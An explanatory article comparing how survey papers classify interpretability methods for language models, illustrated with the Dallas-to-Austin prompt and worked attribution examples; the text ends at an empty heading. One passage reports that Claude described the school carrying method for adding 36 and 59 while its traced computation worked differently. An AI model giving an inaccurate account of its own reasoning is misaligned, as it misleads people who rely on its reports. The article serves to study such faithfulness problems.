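# What interpretability methods for language models explain: how surveys classify them, and how the categories compare

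## What is there to explain in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Engineers write the procedure that trains a model, but they do not write the rules by which it answers. Those rules are encoded in billions of unlabeled numbers that the training procedure has adjusted. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude's developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

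Interpretability research tries to close this gap. Its methods explain models in terms of different things, from the words of the prompt to the data that a model learned from. Survey papers differ in how they group these methods into families, partly because "explaining a model" can mean several things.

The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows where the different kinds of explanation come from. A capable model continues with "Austin". Neither "Austin" nor "Texas" appears in the prompt, so the model must either combine two facts (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or have the whole answer stored from training. Anthropic's researchers studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and others have since used the example as a test case.

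### From the prompt to "Austin"

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and look up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a large learned table. Both occurrences of "the" in the prompt get the same vector. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran the prompt with "Fact:" in front of it on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google with about four billion adjustable numbers, or weights. Each of its vectors has 2,560 numbers.

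At this stage, a person could already ask which words of the prompt mattered. Would the answer change without "capital", or with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas"? Input attribution addresses such questions by scoring each part of the input for its influence on the output. Many surveys call it feature attribution, where a "feature" is a part of the input. The prompt with "Oakland" is a counterfactual, a copy of the input with one thing changed.

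The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in this model. A layer adds to each vector in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the steps, leaving out some rescaling, as

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h″ for those that leave it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original table entry plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

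The attention step moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work side by side. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one. A better match gives a position a larger weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions, applies one more learned transformation, and adds the result to the running total. The model predicts the next word from the last position, so whatever it has computed about Dallas has to reach the last word, "is", through some head.

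The second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. Its working parts are neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵤ g(x · inᵤ) outᵤ

Neuron u compares the incoming vector x with a learned pattern inᵤ. A simple nonlinear function g turns the strength of the match into one number, the neuron's activation, which sets how much of a second learned vector, outᵤ, is added to the running total. Many newer models use a more elaborate version of this step, but its parts play similar roles.

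If each of the prompt's eight words is one token, Gemma's 34 layers produce 272 vectors, or roughly 700,000 numbers, and anyone who has the weights can record all of them. Knowing what they mean is harder, and it raises two kinds of question. The first is about the vectors, which researchers call activations. For example, does the vector above "Dallas" contain the information that Dallas is in Texas? To find out, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property from the activations. The second is about the model's components, such as neurons, heads and whole layers. Which of them produced "Austin", and what did each contribute? A set of connected components that is said to carry out a particular behaviour is called a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that studies of several models have found much the same circuit for the Dallas question,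 which goes from city to state and from state to capital.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another learned table and gets one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

In Zahedi and colleagues' run, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 92%. To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole computation again. A paragraph therefore takes about a hundred separate predictions, while many interpretability methods explain one prediction at a time.

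The weights come from training. For each position in a large body of text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Over the whole corpus, this maximises the sum of log P(next token | all tokens before it). Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions. So a person can also ask which training texts contributed to the answer "Austin". These might include an article on Texas, a list of state capitals, or, as Anthropic points out, the same question with its answer. Training data attribution tries to estimate which examples influenced an output. Barez and colleagues remark that many of its methods attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and ignore the internal computation.

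Finally, one can ask the model to explain its answer. A chat model will readily write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call such text a self-explanation. The model generates it token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the explanation is another output with its own causes. It can affect the answer only if the model writes it first, because it then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the answer.

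### The target and the explaining factor

The walk-through explains an answer with five kinds of explaining factor: input words, activations, components, training examples and the model's stated reasons. What a factor explains is called the target. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, use the philosophers' terms, *explanandum* for the target and *explanans* for the factor. They blame much of the confusion in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) on papers that leave the target unclear. Their examples of explaining factors are inputs, data and intermediate parts of the model. They don't include the model's stated reasons, perhaps because such explanations became common only once models could write fluent ones.

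In the Dallas case, it is easy to change the target of the explanation without noticing. "Why Austin?" could be a question about the world, which the history of Texas answers. Freiesleben and König list this as a separate target from the model's prediction, and a full answer to it may include nothing about the model. Even when the target is the prediction, "why Austin rather than Houston?" differs from "why Austin rather than Sacramento?". The word "capital" probably matters most for the first question and "Dallas" for the second. Ferrando and colleagues describe input attribution methods that include such a contrast, because a score for "Austin" alone combines everything that favours the word, including grammar. A target can also be a pattern across many outputs, such as the model usually getting state capitals right, or something inside the network, such as what a certain attention head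 does.

Loose phrases hide these differences. Input attribution explains an output in terms of the input, by scoring each piece of the input for its relevance to a prediction. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of interpretability in language processing, defines the method this way but at one point refers to "explaining the raw input", which could be misread as explaining why the user typed "Dallas".

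The phrase "explaining the activations" can mislead because it is literally true of only some methods. When a researcher trains a probe to find out what information the vector at the token "Dallas" contains, the activation is what she is trying to explain. When she replaces that vector with one from another run and observes how the answer changes, a technique called patching, she is using the activation to explain the answer. A survey can reasonably group both as "internal methods" because both examine the model's internals, but they answer different questions.

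### Distinctions that cut across the factors

Surveys also classify methods by properties that have little to do with the explaining factor. A local explanation concerns one input, for example that "Dallas" raised the probability of "Austin" in a particular prompt. A global explanation concerns behaviour over many inputs, such as how strongly the name of the city affects the answer on average over hundreds of similar questions. Local explanations can often be combined into a global one. Which kind people want depends on their work. Calderon and Reichart had a language model label about 2,000 papers, and checked a sample by hand. Two thirds of the papers in healthcare, where the individual patient's case matters most, used local explanations, while three quarters of those in neuroscience used global ones.

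Post-hoc methods analyze a trained model without changing it. People normally use input attribution this way. Intrinsic methods are built into the model, which relies on them to produce its answers. The usual example is a concept bottleneck model, in which a network must first express the input in human-named concepts, such as "state: Texas", and a simple second stage computes the answer from those concepts alone.

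This distinction also underlies a disagreement over terminology. Some researchers in explainable AI reserve "interpretable" for models whose workings people can follow directly and "explainable" for models that need a post-hoc method. Calderon and Reichart observe that much of the literature on language models uses the two terms interchangeably. They do so too, but they distinguish between extracting an insight from a model and communicating it. Readers can therefore infer very little about a paper's method from the word "explainability" in its title.

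Methods also differ in the access they need. Anyone who can send text to a model can replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and compare the answers; surveys call methods of this sort model-agnostic. Probing needs the activations, which only the developer has for most commercial models. One large group of input attribution methods also needs the network's internals, even though these methods explain the answer in terms of the input. They need the internals because they compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the score for "Austin" is to small changes in each token's vector.

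Evidence can be correlational or causal. Zahedi and colleagues decoded the activations above "Dallas" into words and found "Texas" ranked highly. This is correlational evidence, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. In their wider set of questions about cities, for example, the state or country was also readable at the last position, but the model did not use it there. To get causal evidence, they edited one of the activations above "Dallas", replacing the part that reads as "Texas" with "California". The model then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 89%, which showed that changing the activation changed the answer.

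Researchers can get causal evidence without access to a model's internals, because swapping a word in the prompt is also an intervention. Even so, only about 5% of the language-processing papers in Calderon and Reichart's collection, and about 2% of the papers from other fields, used methods that Calderon and Reichart count as causal.

### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. For example, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a plausible explanation of the answer "Austin" for any model that gives it. The explanation is faithful only if the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. If the model had memorised the answer to the whole question, the explanation would be false but equally plausible.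 Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons.

Anthropic found a case in which Claude's explanation of its arithmetic did not match its computation. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. When the researchers traced the computation, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Measuring faithfulness in general is much harder than this example suggests, because researchers seldom have an independent record of what the model did.

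Usefulness is how much an explanation helps a particular person with a particular task. A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. A complete and accurate list of neurons may help a developer fix a model that names the wrong capital, but it doesn't help a traveller who wants to check the answer. Freiesleben and König argue that every method should start from such a purpose, because the purpose determines how to test the method.

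Methods differ in how much computing, data, access to the model and human time they need to produce an explanation. Swapping a word in the prompt takes one more run of the model. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours of human effort to make sense of the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

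## How do survey papers sort the methods?

Explanations differ in what they explain, the factors they explain it with, their scope, and the access they need to the model. A survey can start by sorting methods on any of these. Calderon and Reichart, whose survey first appeared in July 2024, use several at once. They list seven paradigms, or families of methods, and separately list properties for comparing the families.

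### Seven paradigms and their properties

The main property is what Calderon and Reichart call the explained mechanism. They use the word broadly, for any process in the system, from the whole model down to a single neuron. They distinguish four types and name each by its two ends:

- Input-output: how the words of the prompt lead to "Austin".
- Concept-output: how an idea that the text conveys, such as which state the city is in, affects the answer.
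- Input-internal: how the model represents the prompt, for example whether the vector above "Dallas" encodes Texas.
- Internal-internal: what a part of the network does, for example an attention head that carries information about the state to the last word.

Concept-output explanations are mainly for long texts. Word-by-word scores are easy to read for the eight-word Dallas prompt, but a score for every word of a contract would overwhelm most people. They may find a few scores for ideas in the text easier to understand.

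Of the remaining properties, scope means local or global, and time means post-hoc or intrinsic. Access separates model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones, which need the model itself. Presentation is the form in which people receive the result. In condensed form, the classification looks like this:

| Paradigm | Mechanism | Scope | Time | Access | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | input-output, concept-output | local | post-hoc | either | scores, visualisation |
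| Probing and clustering | input-internal | global | post-hoc | specific | scores |
| Mechanistic interpretability | internal-internal | global | post-hoc | specific | visualisation |
| Diagnostic sets | input-output | global | post-hoc | agnostic | scores |
| Counterfactuals | input-output, concept-output | either | post-hoc | either | scores, examples |
| Natural language explanations | input-output | local | intrinsic | specific | text |
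| Self-explaining models | input-output | either | intrinsic | specific | scores, examples, text |

Methods from different paradigms can have the same properties. A diagnostic set, for example, is a collection of test questions that checks one ability, such as naming state capitals. It is input-output, global, post-hoc and model-agnostic, and it produces scores. A counterfactual method can have all of these properties too. Calderon and Reichart still consider the difference between the two important, because changing one thing in a text shows what that thing causes, while comparing scores across groups of questions shows only a correlation. They explain that the table has no column for causality because it belongs to particular methods more than to paradigms.

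Some experiments fit two categories, as the surveys acknowledge. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in a prompt to see whether the output changes fits their description of perturbation, a type of feature attribution. It also fits their definition of a counterfactual, because it changes one thing in a text and keeps the rest. The label depends mostly on whether the researcher reports a score for the word "Dallas" (feature attribution) or the two prompts with their answers (counterfactual).

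The row for natural language explanations, roughly their name for self-explanations, has the least convincing labels. Calderon and Reichart call all of these explanations intrinsic, even those that a model writes after its answer, which the answer can't depend on. They also call the paradigm model-specific, although users can ask a model for its reasons through a chat window. In this row, "specific" seems to mean that the explanation must come from the model that gave the answer.

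Training data attribution has no row. All four mechanisms start from an input or from something inside the network, so none can start from a training document. Only one kind of self-explaining model uses training examples, and it answers by finding the stored examples nearest to the new input.

### Where the paradigms came from

Calderon and Reichart say earlier surveys inspired their paradigms, and they name eleven. Those surveys had different subjects, which helps explain why the list is uneven.

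Belinkov and Glass's *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) appeared when much of the work concerned recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Calderon and Reichart classify it as a survey of model analysis and cite it when they describe diagnostic sets. These test sets are one of the oldest tools in the field, and language researchers used them as early as 1990.

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky et al., 2020) sorts explanations by whether they concern one prediction (local) or the whole model (global), and by whether they arise as part of the prediction (self-explaining) or take extra work afterwards (post-hoc). A decision tree is global and self-explaining, since the tree shows the whole procedure. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, is local and post-hoc. These categories do not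 record what an explanation is made of, and only four of the papers covered gave global explanations, so the survey also sorts by technique. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), the techniques include feature importance and surrogate models, which are simple stand-ins for a complicated model. These two overlap because researchers often fit a surrogate to find out which features mattered, as with LIME.

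Later surveys often covered one part of the grid. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) covers local methods, both post-hoc and intrinsic. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), by Madsen and colleagues, covers only post-hoc methods. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024), by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, focuses on one quality of explanations, faithfulness. Calderon and Reichart follow that survey and others in distinguishing between models that first produce an explanation and then predict from it alone, and models that still have access to the input when they predict.

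### Sorting by depth, by question and by explaining factor

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sorts interpretability methods into four paradigms, ordered from the outside of the model inwards. Behavioural methods treat the model as a black box and study how its outputs change with its inputs. Attributional methods use gradients to trace an output back to parts of the input. Concept-based methods search the activations for high-level ideas the researcher has chosen in advance, often with probes. Mechanistic methods start from the network's parts and try to work out the computation it performs.

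This order splits input attribution methods between two categories. Bereska and Gavves list LIME and Shapley values (which divide credit among the input words) under behavioural methods, because both need only the model's inputs and outputs. They put gradient methods under attributional ones. Either kind can score how much the word "Dallas" mattered, so a user might wonder why they are in separate categories.

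Methods that go deeper do not always give more causal evidence, although the order also suggests they do, since swapping a word is already an intervention and reading "Texas" off an activation only observes the model. Bereska and Gavves allow for this when they sort the mechanistic methods on four dimensions: whether a method observes or intervenes, whether it applies during or after training, how much of the model it covers, and how complete an account it gives. Six of the methods in this second table only observe, including probing, which they had already placed under concept-based methods.

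Surveys mean different things by "local" and "global", which can mislead anyone who reads several of them. Bereska and Gavves use "locality" for how much of the network a method examines, from single neurons to the whole network, and they label patching local. Calderon and Reichart use "scope" for how many inputs an explanation covers, and they label all of mechanistic interpretability global. The two meanings differ for Anthropic's circuit for the Dallas prompt, which runs through much of the network but explains the answer to only one prompt.

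Ferrando and colleagues sort methods by the question they answer. One group locates the parts of the input or the model components responsible for a prediction, and the other decodes the information that activations hold. Patching an attention head to see whether the model still predicts "Austin" belongs to the first group, and training a probe for "Texas" belongs to the second, though both could be classed as "internal methods."

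The scheme mostly sorts methods on one basis, but some methods fit it poorly. Ferrando and colleagues describe training data attribution as another dimension of input attribution, which extends "input" from the current prompt to the documents the model was trained on. Their decoding category also covers experiments that erase a concept from the activations, although such experiments can show whether the model uses the concept. None of their main headings covers self-explanations or models built to be readable.

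Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide on the explaining factor alone. For a model's output f(x), they define three sets of scores:

- φᵢ(x), the influence of part i of the input;
- ψⱼ(x), the influence of training example j;
- γₖ(x), the contribution of component k.

In the Dallas case, φ could score the word "Dallas", ψ an article about Texas, and γ a single attention head. The target stays the same throughout, and the three factors are easy to tell apart. (The techniques for computing the scores are another matter, since Zhang and colleagues argue that all three kinds share them.)

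This scheme divides methods more cleanly than any other here, but it does so by covering less, since it includes only explanations that score each factor for its effect on an output. A probe that finds "Texas" above "Dallas" assigns no such score, and neither does a model that writes out its reasons. Circuits fit awkwardly because, although Zhang and colleagues allow a whole circuit to count as one component, its score would leave out how the parts connect, which is usually what the researcher wanted to know.

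*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a looser version of the same three-way split: the raw features of the text, the knowledge inside the model, and the role of samples. The "knowledge" category can include probing. The "samples" category covers few-shot learning as well as training, but few-shot examples are also inputs because they are part of the prompt.

### Sorting by the kind of model

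Two surveys sort methods first by the kind of model being explained. One of them, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), separates models fine-tuned for one task from prompted models, which it divides into base models and assistants. For fine-tuned models, it divides explanations into local ones, based on feature attribution, attention, examples or natural language, and global ones, based on probes, single neurons or concepts.

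Separating methods for fine-tuned models from methods for chat models made sense in 2023. Fine-tuned models such as BERT typically had up to a billion parameters and gave one label per text, and most existing methods suited them. Chat models were new and raised other questions, such as how a model learns from examples in its prompt. But the part on fine-tuned models also covers work on models that were not fine-tuned classifiers. Zhao and colleagues report there that Anthropic scaled a training data attribution method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

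Their category of example-based explanations mixes two kinds of example that have little in common. Adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that the model fails) and counterfactuals are altered copies of the input, while the influence of training data concerns documents from the training set.

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the model they explain. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text in both directions, decoder-only models such as GPT-4 generate it from left to right, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two designs. These categories divide models cleanly, but the methods overlap. The survey's overview table lists 24 methods, eight for each architecture, and every architecture has two kinds of feature attribution. The table lists classifier-based probes under encoder-only and encoder-decoder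 models but not under decoder-only ones. This omission could mislead a newcomer, because Ferrando and colleagues cite several studies that use probes on decoder-only models. It probably reflects the choice of example papers. The table also leaves out training data attribution.

### Post-hoc, intrinsic or mechanistic?

Suppose a chat model answers "Austin" and then gives its reasons. Madsen and colleagues would call this explanation post-hoc because it follows the prediction, while Calderon and Reichart would call it intrinsic because the model itself produces it. Palikhe and colleagues use neither term and label self-explanations "prompt-time". Each label is defensible, but because they differ, counts of "intrinsic methods" may not be comparable across surveys.

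*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A model's stated reasons would pass this test only if they come before the answer and altering them would alter it.

Some experiments on ordinary models also pass this test. For example, when Zahedi and colleagues edited "Texas" into "California", they changed an interpretable part of an activation, and the answer changed with it. Gao and colleagues nonetheless count such causal interventions as post-hoc, along with sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that break activations down into candidate concepts. For a method not to count as post-hoc, they seem to also require that the model's designers made the part readable when they built or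 trained the model. With that condition, the division works well enough.

Within intrinsic interpretability, they distinguish five design principles:

- functional transparency, where people can read the model's operations as mathematics;
- concept alignment, where internal variables match human concepts;
- representational decomposability, where different meanings occupy separate parts of the activations;
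- explicit modularisation, where a visible routing step sends each input to particular modules;
- latent sparsity induction, where training encourages the model to use only a few of its pathways at a time.

Gao and colleagues say these categories can overlap. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, which makes it both modular and sparse.

Surveys also disagree about how mechanistic interpretability relates to the division between post-hoc and inherently interpretable methods. Gao and colleagues treat the analysis of a finished model's internals as post-hoc. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third field, separate from both. Bereska and Gavves list intrinsic methods as one kind of mechanistic method. A method can be both post-hoc and mechanistic, because the first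 term describes when researchers apply it and the second describes what they look at and what they try to show.

### Two criteria for "mechanistic"

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues set two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must study the model's internals (its activations, components or other learned parameters). It must also make causal claims and support them with interventions, such as patching a component, removing it ("ablation"), or pushing the activations in a chosen direction ("steering").

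Three experiments on the Dallas prompt show how the conditions work together. Swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland" is an intervention, but it changes only the model's input. Reading "Texas" off an activation examines the model's internals without changing them. Editing "Texas" into "California" inside the model meets both conditions, so it is the only mechanistic experiment of the three. Whether a tool counts as mechanistic can therefore depend on how researchers use it. Barez and colleagues say that an ordinary probe shows only what information is decodable, but that it can become mechanistic when researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model.

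Barez and colleagues do not apply the criteria consistently. By the same reasoning, a sparse autoencoder that only lists candidate concepts should not qualify either, and they warn that many of the concepts it finds may have no causal role. Yet they give sparse autoencoders as a standard example of a mechanistic method. Their formal definition, later in the survey, requires only that a study examine internal computations in relation to behaviour, and does not mention intervention. The strict version seems more useful because readers know what kind of evidence to expect, though the loose version is closer to how researchers use the word "mechanistic".

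Their text describes five families of methods: behavioural, concept-based, input attribution, probing and mechanistic. In their table of trade-offs they fold probing into the concept-based family:

| Family | What it does | Strengths | Limits and suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Examines outputs for many inputs | Fast; covers many risks | Does not reveal the computation; suits monitoring and triage |
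| Input attribution | Finds the inputs with most influence | Explains at the level of tokens; scales well | Does not show how the model uses the inputs; suits auditing and debugging |
| Concept-based, including probes | Finds readable concepts in the model, or makes the model use them | Shows what information is present; helps to target changes | Needs an intervention to count as mechanistic; suits locating information and early detection |
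| Mechanistic | Analyses computations and their causes | Reveals algorithms; helps to target changes | Takes much computing; suits cases that require causal understanding |

The concept-based family groups methods that explain models through concepts but otherwise have little in common. A probe examines a finished model, while a concept bottleneck model is built from the start to reason through human-named concepts. Barez and colleagues allow that concept bottleneck models could even count as mechanistic, since people can change the concepts and see the answer change.

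Barez and colleagues recommend mechanistic methods for verifying that a model lacks a capability. They rightly note that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But mechanistic methods may not be able to verify absence either, because mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, as Barez and colleagues also say, and an incomplete account of a network cannot rule out an undiscovered pathway.

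### The same methods in four schemes

The next table shows where ten kinds of method fall in four of the classifications. A dash means the classification has no category for that method. "Reading activations as words" refers to the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to an activation from an earlier layer.

| Method | Calderon and Reichart | Bereska and Gavves | Ferrando and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
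|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or altering words and scoring the effect | feature attributions | behavioural | locating (inputs) | input |
| Gradients for each input word | feature attributions | attributional | locating (inputs) | input |
| Test set for one ability | diagnostic sets | behavioural | – | – |
| Probe | probing | concept-based, also mechanistic | decoding | – |
| Reading activations as words | mechanistic | mechanistic | decoding | – |
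| Sparse autoencoder | mechanistic | mechanistic | decoding | – |
| Patching a component | mechanistic | mechanistic | locating (components) | component |
| Training data attribution | – | mechanistic ("exemplar methods") | locating (inputs) | training data |
| Self-explanation | natural language explanations | – | – | – |
| Model built to be readable | self-explaining models | mechanistic ("intrinsic methods") | – | – |

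The two schemes that have a heading for mechanistic work put patching and sparse autoencoders in that category because both methods examine the network's internals. Ferrando and colleagues separate the two and group patching with input attribution, because patching and attribution both look for what was responsible for the model's answer. The logit lens and probes are also closely related, since both read information from an activation, but Calderon and Reichart separate them because a researcher who trains a probe knows in advance what to look for.

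Bereska and Gavves include training data attribution almost by accident. They define exemplar methods as finding real inputs that strongly activate a neuron or a layer, but one of their examples is the Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters, which traces outputs to the training texts that influenced them.

Surveys differ in the names they use as well as the categories. One method uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to test whether a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Zhao and colleagues call this "parameter-free probing", although it uses no classifier and doesn't examine the activations. Calderon and Reichart would class the test set as a diagnostic set. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the field follows no single taxonomy. It lists gradient-based attribution and feature attribution as separate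 groups, while most surveys treat gradients as one way to do feature attribution.

Much of this variety comes from the surveys' different purposes. Calderon and Reichart focus on the people who receive explanations, so they record scope, access and presentation, which matter to a physician with one patient or a regulator comparing several companies' models. Zhang and colleagues want three research communities to borrow from each other, which is easier if every explanation has the same mathematical form. Gao and colleagues point out that other surveys already cover post-hoc methods at length, so they put all of these methods in one category and divide intrinsic designs into five finer ones.

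Bereska and Gavves compare the shift towards studying models' internals to psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. The comparison makes their four paradigms seem like stages of progress, the last of which is the subject of their review. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers similar ground but is organised by research question, to help beginners find a problem to work on.

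A survey can also include a method for practical reasons even if the method fails the survey's own criteria. Barez and colleagues say that training data attribution fails their two criteria, but they give it a full chapter because researchers increasingly look inside a model for clues to where a behaviour came from, and then search the training data to check.

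## How does the output depend on the input?

The simplest way to see what an answer depends on is to change the prompt and compare the answers. Input attribution uses such comparisons to score every word by how much the answer depends on it. Counterfactual methods focus on one chosen change, and diagnostic sets collect a model's answers to many prompts that test the same ability.

### Occlusion and gradients

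The simplest input attribution method removes one word and records how far the output falls. If f(x) is the probability of "Austin" given the full prompt x, then

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i).

Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to Occlusion, a method for image models that covers part of a picture with a grey square. Language researchers often call it leave-one-out.

Scoring words one at a time misses how they work together. In a longer prompt, such as "the capital of Texas, the state containing Dallas, is", a model can still answer if either "Texas" or "Dallas" is deleted, so both words would score close to zero, although the model needs one of them. Deleting words also produces text unlike a model's usual input, such as "the capital of the state containing is", and part of the fall in the probability of "Austin" may come from the broken grammar.

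Gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes, avoid deleting anything. Each number in a word's vector has its own gradient, so researchers need a way to combine them. A common one is to multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products:

score of word i = Σ_d x_{i,d} × ∂f/∂x_{i,d}

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the weight, and each product is exactly what that input added to the sum. A language model is far from linear, so the products only describe its behaviour very close to the actual prompt.

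*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how gradients can miss an input that matters. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though f would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Similarly, when a model is almost certain of "Austin", small changes to the word vectors can have almost no effect on the probability, even if the words were essential to the prediction.

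Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any input. For text they use vectors of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i indexes one number in one word's vector, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the small example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in f. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

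The method can reveal faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The phrase "how many" correctly counted towards a numeric answer, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. Their baseline, a vector of zeros, is less satisfying because it doesn't correspond to any word. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

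They also require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however differently they compute it. This is sensible if the aim is to explain outputs by inputs, but it means the scores cannot show whether the model identified Texas before answering "Austin". A model that identifies the state first and a model that has stored the whole answer would get identical scores if they agreed on every input.

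### LIME and Shapley values

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x, such as exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
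4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, using at most K words.

The scores are the fitted coefficients of a simple imitation of the model near one input. If the model behaves in a complicated way even there, the imitation may be poor, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can measure how well it fits. The random copies also add some noise, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME.

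An example from the LIME paper shows why people like the method. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the message headers, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

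Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To score a word, one adds it to every possible selection of the other words and averages the gains. If F is the set of all words and S a selection that leaves out word i,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i. Two words have two orderings, and each counts for half.

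For the Dallas prompt, suppose that only "capital" and "Dallas" can be missing and that blanks replace them. These probabilities are illustrative:

| Words present | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.02 |
| "capital" only | 0.04 |
| "Dallas" only | 0.10 |
| both | 0.92 |

Adding "Dallas" when neither word is present gains 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, and adding it when "capital" is already present gains 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88. The Shapley value of "Dallas" is the average of these gains, 0.48. For "capital", the gains are 0.02 and 0.82, which average 0.42. The two Shapley values add up to 0.90, the difference between having both words and having neither. Occlusion would give 0.88 for "Dallas" and 0.82 for "capital". These add up to 1.70 because occlusion counts the joint effect of the words twice.

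*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the popular SHAP software and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The paper also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it drops the limit on the number of words and uses particular weights, which favour copies that keep almost all or almost none of the words.

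The proof doesn't define what it means for a word to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the words that might have filled the gaps, given the words that remain. This average is hard to compute, so practical versions often treat the features as independent, which is a poor assumption for words in a sentence.

Such properties also do not single out one method. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because raising the second makes no difference along the path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each number half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both sets of scores add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues devised this example, and they concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

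### Do the scores depend on the model?

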